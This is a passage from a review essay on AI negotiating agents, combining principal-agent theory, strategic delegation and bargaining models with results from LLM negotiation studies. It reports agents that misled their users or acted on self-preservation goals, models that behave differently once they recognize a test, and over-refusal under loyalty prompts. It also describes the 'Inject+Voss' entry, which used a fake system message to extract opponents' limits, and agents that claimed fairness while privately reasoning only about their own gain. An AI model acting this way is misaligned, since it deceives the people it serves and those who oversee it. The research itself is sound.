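The user rarely builds the agent, so the agent may also serve the interests of other parties, including model providers, platforms and advertisers. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) calls these parties *shadow principals*. Search engines and social media already serve such parties, but an agent can make the purchase as well as rank the options. An advertisement on a web page loses its value when software rather than a person reads the page, which gives advertisers a reason to seek influence over agents. Stocker and Lehr therefore expect some advertising money to move into AI development.

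Their essay argues from incentives and doesn't measure how often agents favor a shadow principal. In the bicycle sale, for example, suppose the marketplace pays the provider of the buyer's agent a commission of 5% of the price. If the agent negotiates the price down from $90 to $80, the buyer saves $10 and the provider loses 50 cents. If the negotiation fails, the provider loses the whole commission of $4 or more. The provider would therefore like the agent to close quickly rather than hold out for a lower price.

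An agent with that bias would concede early, but so might one whose developers had merely trained it to be agreeable, and the buyer couldn't tell the two apart. Disclosing the commission would help, but Stocker and Lehr think transparency solves only part of the problem, because users may not understand what their dependence on a provider means and often can't change the model. They also point out that the better an agent serves its user, the more the user will trust it, and the more damage it can do if it later acts against the user's interests.

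### Contract theory without wages

Rauba and colleagues argue that researchers should treat multi-agent AI systems as principal–agent problems. Their main case is a supervising agent that hands out subtasks, but they also apply the argument to human principals. The subordinate agents see documents and results that the supervisor doesn't. Nobody can reliably infer their intentions from the model's internal numbers, and an agent's explanation of a decision may not match the process that produced it. If the agents also have conflicting goals, both conditions for a principal–agent problem are present.

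On this view, an agent that secretly works against its principal is a case of moral hazard, and one that pretends to be loyal to win trust it will later abuse is a case of adverse selection. Rauba and colleagues think these terms make some of AI safety's newer vocabulary unnecessary. The comparison is more useful, though, if the economists' remedies also work for AI agents.

Performance pay doesn't transfer well to AI agents. Its closest equivalent is the reward signal that developers use in training, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare to a contract in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). But a shopper who hires a finished agent can't change its training. Rauba and colleagues defend the assumption that agents maximize utility because developers train them to optimize objectives, but they acknowledge that reward signals have not stopped models from developing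 goals of self-preservation. The agents that Pan and colleagues observed don't fit the assumption well, since they misled their own users without earning more by it. They resemble unreliable employees more than calculating ones, so it isn't clear that a bonus would have helped.

The benefits of reputation partly carry over from human brokers to AI agents. A human broker behaves well to win future business, but an agent has no income to protect. Its provider does, so bad reviews can discipline the provider for faults that customers notice, but not for a hidden commission. A track record still helps people choose between agents, even if it gives the software no motive to improve.

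Testing before hiring works better for software than for people because the tests can be repeated. Anthropic could rerun whole markets, but an employer can't put an applicant through the same negotiation fifty times. Standard tests of loyalty now exist, such as the one in *Loyal Agents* (2026), which has 10,298 samples across 42 kinds of scenario. However, a model may recognize such a test and behave differently afterwards, which is the adverse selection that Rauba and colleagues describe.

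Monitoring doesn't depend on pay either, but it can use up the time that delegation was supposed to save. People often hire an agent because they lack its skills, which also makes it hard for them to check its work. Kolt adds that agents may act too fast for humans to supervise, and that AI monitors are prone to the same faults as the agents they watch. Checking simple records can still expose simple lies. The users in Pan and colleagues' study couldn't see the messages between the agents, which would have shown them that the offer was $48.

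Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss two ways to cope with an incomplete contract, neither of which requires wages. The parties can plan to revise the contract as they learn more, which an agent does when it stops to ask what its principal wants. They can also leave the gaps for a better-informed third party to fill, as courts do.

### A duty of loyalty

Courts fill many of the gaps between human principals and agents with a duty of loyalty. Kolt describes the American version, as given in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law. An agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. It may not profit privately from the transaction, help the other side, compete with the principal or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else. The commission on the bicycle would clearly be a problem under this rule.

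Kolt favors a similar duty for AI agents. It would expose conflicts of interest before they did harm, and users wouldn't have to write an instruction against every possible betrayal. Under one variant, an agent would be presumed disloyal unless it could explain how its actions promote the user's interests. John Nay makes a related argument in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023). A saver who asks an AI adviser to maximize the chance of a comfortable retirement can't describe every situation the adviser will face, and legal standards have long helped people cooperate when instructions are that vague.

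One objection is that the duty of loyalty specifies what developers should build but not how. Kolt concedes that translating loyalty into software is, on some level, the whole problem of AI alignment. Another objection is that the law recognizes only people, organizations and governments as agents, so the duty would probably have to fall on the provider. That works in the commission example, where the provider has a motive to be disloyal and the money to pay damages. It works less well for Project Swap, because an agent that misjudges someone's taste in books hasn't been disloyal. The related duty to give the principal all the information the agent has is even harder to enforce, because researchers can't yet reliably establish what information a model has.

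Attempts to make agents more loyal have also had side effects. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models that acted for one person among others and found that some refused too much. Instructions that stressed loyalty brought the rate of harm for a Claude Sonnet model to 19.4%. But neither these instructions nor additional training reduced both leaks and excessive refusals, because when one fell, the other rose. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* criticizes this test for letting a language model play the other party, which makes the scores depend partly on the opponent.

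Limiting an agent's authority protects the buyer while relying less on the agent's competence and loyalty. If the payment system refuses any purchase above $80, the agent can't buy a $95 bicycle, whether it is confused, careless or working for someone else. But the limit also blocks an $85 bicycle that the buyer would have been glad to have. Requiring his approval for anything above $80 would avoid this, though it would interrupt him. He also needs good information to decide well, so the request should show the other side's actual offer.

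The same limits have to cover any helpers, or subagents, the agent brings in. Human agents generally can't appoint subagents unless they reasonably believe the person they represent consents, or an emergency leaves no time to ask. Kolt thinks this rule could be adapted for AI agents, but the rule doesn't settle whether a subagent should report to the agent that created it or directly to the person they both serve.

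## What instructions should a person give an agent that will face other agents?

Game theorists have known since the 1950s that it can be a mistake to give a loyal agent the obvious instruction, which is to pursue exactly what its principal wants. In the bicycle game, suppose the seller orders her agent to open hard, nobody can revoke the order, and the buyer's agent knows about it. The buyer's agent now gets 10 by opening modestly and 5 by opening hard, so it opens modestly and the seller gets $30. If the seller's agent had been free to pursue her interests, it would have had to guess what the buyer's agent would do.

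The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a player can gain by giving up options, as long as the other players know about it. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with irreversible instructions as one way to do this, and gives salespeople, lawyers and athletes' agents as everyday examples. The buyer can do the same, and if both principals bind their agents to open hard, each gets 5.

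A principal can also constrain an agent more loosely, by giving it a goal that differs from the principal's own and letting it choose its moves. Economists call this *strategic delegation* when the principal picks that goal because of how rivals will respond.

### Rewarding an agent for selling too much

John Vickers applied the idea to competing firms in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd worked out what happens when every owner uses it in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). They had human managers in mind, but the argument depends only on the goal the manager pursues.

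Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units sold. Each firm's agent chooses how many units to sell. If the agents sell *q*₁ and *q*₂, the first firm earns *q*₁(120 − *q*₁ − *q*₂), which is highest when *q*₁ is (120 − *q*₂)/2. A faithful agent maximizes its firm's profit, so it sells one unit less for every two extra units it expects its rival to sell. Two faithful agents sell 40 units each at a price of $40, and each firm earns $1,600.

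Now the first owner tells its agent to count an extra $30 for every unit sold. The agent sells (150 − *q*₂)/2, and the rival's faithful agent cuts back in response. They settle at 60 units for the first firm and 30 for the second, at a price of $30. The first firm earns $1,800 and the second $900. The first owner has made more profit with an agent that no longer tries to maximize profit. (With an AI agent the $30 is only a number in its goal. Fershtman and Judd's owners have to pay their managers, but they adjust the fixed salary so that the total cost stays the same.)

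The second owner can do this too. If the rewards are *s* and *t*, the first agent sells (120 + 2*s* − *t*)/3 units at a price of (120 − *s* − *t*)/3. The first firm's profit is the price times the number of units, and it is highest when *s* is 30 − *t*/4. When both owners choose their best reward, each offers $24. The table shows what the firms earn if each owner either leaves its agent faithful or offers that reward.

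| | Second agent faithful | Second agent rewarded $24 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent faithful** | 1,600, 1,600 | 1,024, 1,792 |
| **First agent rewarded $24 per unit** | 1,792, 1,024 | 1,152, 1,152 |

Each owner does better by distorting its agent, whatever the other does. When both do it, each agent sells 48 units, the price falls to $24 and each firm earns $1,152. The owners face a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms earn less than if neither had distorted its agent, although their customers pay less. Each owner has deliberately lowered what Sourbut and colleagues call individual alignment.

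The advice reverses when firms compete by setting prices. Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make, and each sells 120 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Two faithful agents each charge $40, and each firm earns $3,200. If one owner tells its agent to act as though every unit cost $7.50 to make, that agent charges $44 and the rival's agent raises its price to $41. The first firm then earns $3,212 and the second $3,362. If both owners give this instruction, both agents charge $45 and each firm earns $3,375. Both owners gain by making their agents less aggressive, but this time customers lose because they pay higher prices.

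An owner therefore needs to know how the rival's agent will react before choosing which kind of agent to send. A tough agent helps if the rival will back down, and a gentle one if the rival will follow its example. A firm with no competitors has nobody to influence, and Fershtman and Judd prove that with many competitors the distortion shrinks toward zero as their number grows.

A rigid order offers some protection. If the second owner orders its agent to sell exactly 40 units whatever happens, the first owner can't gain from a distorted agent, because its own best reply is also to sell 40. Fershtman and Judd accept that such orders could preserve the $1,600 outcome if demand were certain. They argue that owners wouldn't want them in practice, since the point of an agent is to respond to conditions the owner can't foresee. However, this flexibility also leaves the agent open to a rival's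 pressure.

### When rivals can't see the instructions

In the duopoly, the rival's agent backs down because it knows about the reward. Fershtman and Judd defend the assumption that it knows by noting that managers' contracts last a long time, so competitors would eventually learn their terms. An AI agent's instructions are usually private, and its owner can rewrite them in seconds.

Suppose the first owner adds the $30 reward in secret. The rival's agent expects a faithful opponent and sells 40 units. The first agent sells 55, the price falls to $25, and the firm earns $1,375 instead of $1,600. Making the agent tougher in secret loses money because the rival has no reason to sell less.

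An announcement doesn't solve the problem. If the rival believes it and cuts back to 30 units, the first owner would earn the most by secretly restoring the faithful instructions. Its agent would then sell 45 units and earn $2,025, more than the $1,800. A rival that foresees this has no reason to believe the announcement.

Katz (1991) found in *Game-Playing Agents* that a hidden contract can't commit a player if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and if the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. When these conditions fail, a hidden contract may commit a player. This may matter for language-model agents, because their owners can't fully control them. If everyone knows that a model is stubborn, and its users can't change that with instructions, choosing that model may be a more convincing commitment than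 any private prompt.

*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies contracts that principals announce publicly but can renegotiate in secret. Whether the announcement has any effect depends partly on how a rival's actions directly affect the principal, and on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements, as prices are in the second example above, where a higher price from one agent leads the other to charge more.

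Owners can use visible contracts to cooperate as well as to intimidate. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, prove that if everyone knows the contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats. To see roughly how this could work, suppose each owner in the duopoly tells its agent that all that matters is whether the firm earns at least $1,800. The two firms can earn at most $3,600 together, so both agents can succeed only if each sells 30 units. If one owner sent a greedier agent, the other agent could no longer reach its target and would lose nothing by flooding the market.

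*Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* finds a similar result when owners can revise their visible contracts before the agents begin. The owners can then coordinate on any outcome that earns each of them at least as much as ordinary strategic delegation would, including the outcome with the highest joint profit.

With this cooperation, customers pay $60 instead of $40. Fershtman and Judd left out contracts that reward a manager for a competitor's profits, partly because such contracts might be illegal as a means of collusion.

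### Misinforming an agent that learns

A rival doesn't need to see the instructions if its agent learns from experience. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies agents that play the same game repeatedly and minimize *regret*. In the long run, such an agent does about as well as if it had always chosen the best single action, given how the others played. Each user enters a private fact, such as a production cost, and then leaves the agent to play. Because the agent will optimize for whatever its user reports, it seems that users should enter the truth.

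One of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples is the same duopoly on a smaller scale. In the units used above, the price is 240 minus total sales and each unit costs $120 to make, so the profit per unit is again 120 minus total sales. If both users tell their agents the true cost, they earn $1,600 each. If one user tells its agent that the cost is only $90, this has the same effect as giving it the $30 reward. The agent sells more, the rival's agent learns to sell 30 units, and the dishonest user earns $1,800. If both users choose their reports strategically, they report a cost of $96 and earn $1,152 each.

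The lie works even if it stays secret, because the rival's agent reacts to the sales it observes each round. The user also has less reason to go back on the lie, because restoring the true cost would bring a gain only until the rival's agent learned to raise its sales again. Dube's result that honest reporting can be optimal held the other agents' behavior fixed, but here the lie benefits the user by changing that behavior.

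Users can sometimes gain by lying to their own agents. A firm with low enough costs can understate them so far that it drives its competitor out of the market and earns more than it would have by telling the truth. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, one user has a dominant strategy and gets a payoff of 2 by reporting honestly. If that user exaggerates the value of a different outcome, their agent stops always playing the dominant strategy. The other agent then learns to respond differently, and the first user's average payoff can approach 3.5. When both users misreport as well as they can, their payoffs are close to 3 and 4, and both do better than if they had both been honest. In games of opposed interests such as matching pennies, either user can gain by lying alone, but if both lie optimally, they get exactly what they would have gotten by being honest. Users of bidding agents also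 have an incentive to lie, even in auctions that economists designed to make honesty the best strategy.

These proofs assume that the agents play long enough for their behavior to settle, and that users know enough about the game to choose the right lie. An agent that bargains once with a stranger has no history to learn from. Misinforming an agent can also backfire. Suppose the bicycle's seller tells her agent that her limit is $85 instead of $60. She will get at least $85 from a buyer who would pay $100, but she will lose a buyer who would pay $80. If the first buyer has also told his agent that his limit is $75, there will be no sale, and together they will lose the $40 surplus.

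### A tournament of prompts

None of these models predicts what happens when someone tells a language model to be ruthless or kind. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues studied this in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), using MIT's international competition of February 2025, which produced more than 180,000 negotiations. Each entrant wrote one set of instructions that had to work in any role. Entrants practiced on the sale of a used lamp, saw how their agents did when buying or selling a table, and then revised their instructions for the final.

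In the final, agents from 197 entrants competed in a round robin. They bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Price was the only issue for the chair, but in the other two negotiations each side cared more about some issues than others, so both could gain by trading concessions. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so they differed mainly in their instructions.

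The judges scored agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the total value they created, the impression they made on the other side and the number of messages they needed. An agent that failed to reach a deal got nothing in the price negotiations and 500 points out of a possible 3,500 in the more complex ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt's warmth from 0 to 100 to see which kinds of instructions worked. Warm agents reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations, they also earned more points and created more total value. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less than cold ones, while dominant agents claimed more value. Warm agents did better overall because fewer of their negotiations broke down. An agent that earns $30 per deal will make less overall than one that earns $20 per deal if it closes fewer than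 two-thirds as many deals.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", whose author told it to "secure the best deal for yourself using ruthless tactics". Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it claimed little value. In Schelling's version of the bicycle game, the buyer's agent accepts the smaller share because the alternative is worse. The ruthless agent's opponents often chose no deal instead, which may have hurt the principals they represented in that negotiation. But a reputation for walking away could itself be a useful commitment against a whole field of opponents. The ruthless agent also couldn't use its instructions as a commitment, because its opponents saw only its messages.

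Warm agents got a smaller share of each deal than cold ones, so MIT Sloan's summary that they "consistently outperformed" cold agents is too simple. The entrants also chose their own instructions, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. They had a reason to write warm prompts, because the scoring rewarded agents for being liked. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. Aggressive instructions made no detectable difference in Anthropic's Project Deal.

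An agent can also be both warm and tough. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, then to use everything it learned from listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well at reaching agreements, claiming value and leaving a good impression.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared before it negotiated. As instructed, it worked out its role and goals, how much each issue mattered, the price at which it would walk away and the other side's likely priorities. It then compared several strategies, and it kept all of this reasoning hidden from its opponent. It earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations, ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and made the second-best impression of any agent. Its prompt had many features, so its success doesn't show how much each one contributed. Many newer models reason before they answer without being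 told to, so an instruction to prepare may add less today.

The entry "Inject+Voss" tricked its opponents into revealing their private positions. It sent what looked like a system message, which asked for three offers, from the opening one to the best and final, and promised that "Inject+Voss" wouldn't see the answers. Whenever an opponent later offered less than it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that. The agent was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. Although a principal gains when a rival learns that her agent won't give way, a seller should be careful about telling her true limit to an agent that can't keep a secret, because a rival could find out how far it will give way.

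### Who has the last word

A commitment also fails if the principal can easily overrule the agent. When a seller approves every offer herself, the other side has no reason to treat her agent's refusals as final. *Choose Your Agent*, which compares an advisor, a coach and a delegate, shows that many people want that control anyway.

In that experiment, 243 people played in groups of three, trading colored chips that were worth different amounts to each player. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade and the others accepted or declined. Everyone played three games, one with each kind of help. The advisor suggested a move that the player could change, the coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and the delegate moved without asking. The model behind all three was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

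Afterwards, 44% of participants said they would choose the advisor for another game, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. Groups with access to the delegate gained about 62% of the largest possible surplus, compared with 54% for groups in an earlier study that had no AI. The paper's abstract calls this increase significant, but the p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10 after correcting for testing three kinds of help. The advisor and the coach brought no measurable improvement.

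Players who asked the advisor for an offer changed that offer 29% of the time. Only about 30% of players changed their own offer after hearing from the coach, and 96% of decisions to accept or decline stayed the same. This may be partly because the model took about 10 seconds to respond and each proposal had a 60-second limit, which left players less time to consider the advice.

If the delegate's apparent benefit was real, it came from better offers. It couldn't have come from commitment, because players didn't know who was using AI. In games with the delegate, people who never used it to make proposals earned 21.6% more than the players without AI in the earlier study. Other players' delegates might have improved the market for everyone, but the people who never used it for proposals had chosen not to, and they may have been better bargainers.

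Instructing an agent in advance can also change what people ask for. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch reported in 2018 that people behaved more fairly when they programmed an agent to act for them than when they dealt with someone directly. In one test, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. People acting through an agent offered fairer splits and were less willing to accept unfair ones. A person may be tempted to accept an unfair split because refusing costs money, but an agent told to refuse it will do so, which commits the person to fairness. Part of the effect seems to come from planning ahead, since people who had to decide in advance without an agent also became fairer.

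*Choose Your Agent* cites a 2021 study by Domingos and colleagues in which delegation increased cooperation in a collective-risk dilemma, where a group risks losing everything if its members contribute too little. But *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still treats the effect of delegating to AI on people's cooperation and honesty as an open question. People who programmed an agent for the ultimatum game had to decide which splits to offer and which to refuse. Someone who tells a language model to get the best price it can makes no such decision, and may not become any fairer.

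## How do two agents divide the gain from a deal?

Suppose the bicycle's seller and buyer have both given their agents sensible instructions, and both agents know that the seller will accept no less than $60 and the buyer will pay no more than $100. Any price in between is better for both people than no sale, so the agents can't determine where to settle just from wanting a good price. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) date the formal theory of this problem to John Nash's work in the early 1950s in *Bargaining and markets*. Nash asked what agreement two reasonable bargainers should accept. Ariel Rubinstein later asked what agreement they would reach if they took turns making offers.

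### Nash's four conditions

Nash's 1950 paper describes a bargaining problem by the pairs of utilities the two sides could agree on and the pair they get if they don't. He proposed four conditions for a solution.

- The agreement is Pareto-optimal.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- Measuring one side's utility on a different scale doesn't change the agreement.
- Removing options that the two sides wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the agreement.

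The only rule that meets all four is to choose the agreement with the highest product of the two sides' gains over no deal. If the seller gains *x* dollars from the bicycle, the buyer gains 40 − *x*, and *x*(40 − *x*) is highest when *x* is 20. So the price is $80.

The proof starts by rescaling both utilities so that the agreement with the highest product gives each side a gain of 1. The two gains then add up to at most 2 in every possible agreement. If some agreement had a higher total, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and a large chance of the original one would have a higher product. Now consider a larger problem in which any two gains that add up to 2 or less are possible. The two sides are in identical positions there, so the first two conditions require a gain of 1 each. By the fourth condition, removing the extra options doesn't change the solution, so each side also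 gains 1 in the original problem.

Under this rule, a side does better if it has less to lose from a breakdown. Suppose a second buyer would pay $76 for the bicycle, so the seller gains $16 even if these talks fail. The product is now (*x* − 16)(40 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is 28, so the price rises to $88. A side that dislikes risk does worse. If the buyer's utility is the square root of the dollars he gains, the rule gives him only $13.33 of the original $40 gain. The economist Eric Rasmusen suggests that real bargainers might end up near an even split because whoever has the larger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

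The fourth condition is the most disputed. Suppose the buyer's payment system blocks any price above $80. Nash's solution stays at $80, because the limit removes only prices that the two sides wouldn't have chosen. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution, in which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could gain. The seller could now gain at most $20 and the buyer $40, so they get $13.33 and $26.67, and the price falls to $73.33. So whether a spending limit gets the buyer a better price, as well as protecting him from a bad purchase, depends on which solution the agents use.

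### Taking turns

Nash's conditions describe the agreement but not the talks that lead to it. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), one player proposes a split, and the other accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. The talks can go on forever, but each round of delay reduces what a deal is worth. A player's *discount factor* is the share of the value that remains after one round of delay, so with a factor of 0.9, $20 in the next round is worth $18 now.

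Let the seller go first, with discount factor *s*, and let the buyer's be *b*. Call the amount the seller keeps when she proposes *x*, and the amount the buyer keeps when he proposes *y*. If the buyer rejects an offer, he can get *y* one round later, which is worth *by* to him now. The seller offers him exactly that and keeps *x* = 40 − *by*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 40 − *sx*. Solving the two equations gives

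*x* = 40(1 − *b*)/(1 − *sb*)

If both factors are 0.9, the seller gets about $21.05 and the buyer $18.95. If the buyer's factor is only 0.8, the seller gets $28.57. If this less patient buyer makes the first proposal instead, he gets only $14.29, so patience matters much more here than going first. In every case the players agree in the first round, but the prospect of delay determines the terms.

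Rubinstein's main result is that no other division is the outcome of a *subgame perfect equilibrium*. Ray (2006) notes in *Binding Agreements I* that every split is a Nash equilibrium of this game, since both players could insist on it and refuse anything less. Most of these refusals aren't credible, though. A buyer who expects $20 in the next round values it at $18 now, so he should accept $19 today. Subgame perfection excludes such empty threats by requiring each player's strategy to be a best reply at every point in the game, including points the players never reach.

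An example in which both players have discount factors of 0.9 shows why only one split remains. A proposer can't get more than $40, so a responder can't expect waiting to be worth more than $36. The proposer can therefore secure at least $4. But if the next proposer is sure of $4, the responder will refuse anything below $3.60, so the current proposer can get at most $36.40. Repeating these steps raises the minimum to $7.24 and lowers the maximum to $33.48, and with further repetition both converge to $21.05.

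A deadline also affects the split, because the side that makes the last possible offer can demand everything. The same steps give the first proposer $40 if the talks must end after one round, $4 after two, $36.40 after three and $13.71 after ten.

Real bargaining supports the general idea that more patient bargainers get better deals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations with alternating offers, in which more patient buyers paid lower prices. The exact predictions of Rubinstein's formula are less reliable. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a bargaining agent that starts from the formula but corrects for opponents who don't follow it. The agent offers at least 37% of the money to a human, 26% to another agent and 32% to an opponent it can't identify. It offers humans more because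 people reject lopsided splits even when this costs them money.

Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost for each round. If the player with the lower cost proposes first, that player gets the whole surplus. For example, if an agent that pays one cent per message makes the first offer to an agent that pays two cents, it gets all $40. At any other split, it could threaten to prolong the talks, which would always cost the other agent more. A one-cent difference seems unlikely to decide the split in practice.

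### When a round takes a second

Agents can exchange offers in seconds, which changes the model's predictions. If the sale loses 1% of its value to each side per day of delay, a one-second round costs the two sides less than a thousandth of a cent. As Ray observes, the advantage of going first disappears as the discount factors approach 1. The more patient side still has an advantage, however short the rounds are. If the buyer loses 2% a day and the seller 1%, the seller gets about two-thirds of the surplus under the formula.

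But prices come in whole cents, which undermines the proof. The buyer who expected $20 in the next round was willing to accept slightly less today because waiting would cost him more than he gave up. If waiting costs less than a cent, he would rather wait than give up a cent, so his refusal is credible. Every division in whole cents is then an equilibrium again. Very fast agents, who lose almost nothing by waiting a round, may need a convention to choose one, such as splitting the difference.

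### When each side hides its limit

These models assume that the agents know how much there is to divide. Usually each agent knows only its own principal's limit and has a reason to misstate it, since a buyer who admits he would pay $100 can expect a higher price than one who claims he would pay $80. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that, as a result, no set of rules produces every worthwhile trade if both sides take part voluntarily, act in their own interest and receive no outside subsidy. Their proof assumes one seller, one buyer and one object, whose value to each side is private and independent of its value to the other. Each value can lie anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap.

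The theorem covers every possible form of haggling because of the *revelation principle*. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a trusted coordinator could ask both sides for their true values, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. Neither side would gain by lying, because a lie would only get it the result of a strategy it could have chosen in the original game but didn't. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore needed to examine only rules under which honest reports are an equilibrium.

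Getting the buyer and seller to report their limits honestly is expensive. One way is for the buyer to pay the seller's reported limit and the seller to receive the buyer's reported limit, so that neither can get a better price by lying. In the bicycle sale, the buyer would pay $60 and the seller would receive $100, so an outsider would have to provide the other $40. Other payment schemes can reduce the subsidy in some cases, but none can eliminate it and still let every worthwhile trade go ahead.

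Myerson and Satterthwaite work out the case in which the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If every worthwhile trade took place, the expected gain would be 1/6, but achieving this would require a subsidy of at least 1/6. Without a subsidy, the highest achievable expected gain is 9/64, about 84% as much. The best rules allow a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which blocks the least valuable 44% of worthwhile trades.

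A game studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson achieves this best result. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose both limits on the bicycle could be anything from $0 to $100. In equilibrium, the seller asks for $25 plus two-thirds of her limit, and the buyer offers $8.33 plus two-thirds of his. With limits of $60 and $100, they name $65 and $75 and trade at $70. If the buyer's limit is $80, however, he offers only $61.67, which is below the seller's $65. The sale fails and $20 of surplus is lost, although neither agent has made a mistake.

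A marketplace that profits from the trade makes the loss larger. If the two sides can trade only through a broker who maximizes its own profit, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The expected gain falls to 1/12, and the broker takes half of it.

The impossibility result depends on its assumptions. If the seller's limit is either $60 or $120 and the buyer's is either $40 or $100, a fixed price of $80 produces every worthwhile sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a similar example, but the theorem applies again if there is even a small chance of values in between. They also assume that a dollar is worth the same to someone whether or not they own the object. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop that assumption and show that fully efficient trade is possible if people's utilities don't respond too strongly to their private information.

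When the theorem applies, better agents can't eliminate the loss, so a failed negotiation doesn't by itself show that an agent negotiated badly. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* cites the theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest agents missed some of the possible gains.

### Nine models and a supply contract

Liang and Xu tested how language models handle turn-taking and private information together. In their game, the seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer can resell it for $60 a unit. The buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40, while the seller considers the two equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and both earn nothing if they don't agree within ten rounds. Both agents' prompts included all the other numbers, including both discount factors, but not the equilibrium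 strategy.

The benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side plays its best reply given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability. A buyer with strong demand wants to appear weak, because a weak buyer has less profit to share. When buyers are impatient, a buyer with weak demand can prove it by ordering fewer than 40 units, a sacrifice that wouldn't be worthwhile for a strong buyer. In the benchmark, the two sides agree in the first round if the buyer starts and by the second if the seller starts. They lose almost none of the surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply, because only the buyer has private information and a deal is worthwhile whether demand is strong or weak.

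The study covers 9,840 negotiations with nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The most recent, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer their makers' newest. The main results come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| | All nine models | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Talks that ended in agreement** | 98.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 100% |
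| **Surplus captured, ignoring delay** | 95.4% | 98.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 100% |
| **Average rounds** | 2.98 | 3.25 | 2.93 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| **Surplus left after discounting for delay** | 66.2% | 65.3% | 68.0% | 65.4% | 96.4% |
| **Deals that lost money for one side** | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 19.2% | 0% |

The models nearly always reached a deal and made most of the available profit. Poor contract terms, mainly unsuitable quantities, accounted for 63% of the profit they missed, and failed talks accounted for another 24%. The better models came closer to the best contract but took longer.

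The loss from delay ranged from 21% of the surplus, when both discount factors were 0.9, to 34%, when the buyer's was 0.4. Liang and Xu wrote this discounting into the prompts, and a real round took seconds, so the losses show how well the agents dealt with a stated penalty for waiting rather than what a firm would lose. Some flagship models dealt with it poorly. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the surplus but took 3.75 rounds, which left 50.8% after discounting. Increasing GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high reduced its rounds from 2.95 to 2.53, with no significant change in how it divided the surplus.

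The opening offers explain part of the delay. Sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the best quantities for the two kinds of buyer. Buyers who went first usually proposed a quantity that suited their real demand, but the two sides then haggled over the price. Some buyers with strong demand pretended it was weak. According to a language model that classified their messages and private reasoning, they did so in 14% of their turns on average. In theory, impatient buyers should do this most, but in the experiment they did it least.

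The loss-making contracts were more basic failures, because the prompts told agents never to accept a loss. In one case, a seller proposed 45 units for $900 and assured the buyer that this covered its costs, which were $1,350. Many of these contracts came from GPT-4o-mini, and one side lost money in 36% of its deals. The rate was 20% for Qwen2.5-14B and 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third baseline model and the only one of the three that reasons before answering. The other two were also the oldest models in the study, so age may explain the difference equally well. Either way, a few lines of code could check the profit before an agent signs.

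### Who got the larger share

The models responded to patience in the direction that theory predicts, but less strongly. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer's benchmark share was 13% of the surplus, but the models' buyers got 40%. When the factors were reversed, the benchmark share was 91%, but the models' buyers got 71%. Kindness may not have been what pulled the agents toward an even split, since in more than half of all turns, the classifier found them appealing to fairness in public while their private reasoning was purely self-interested.

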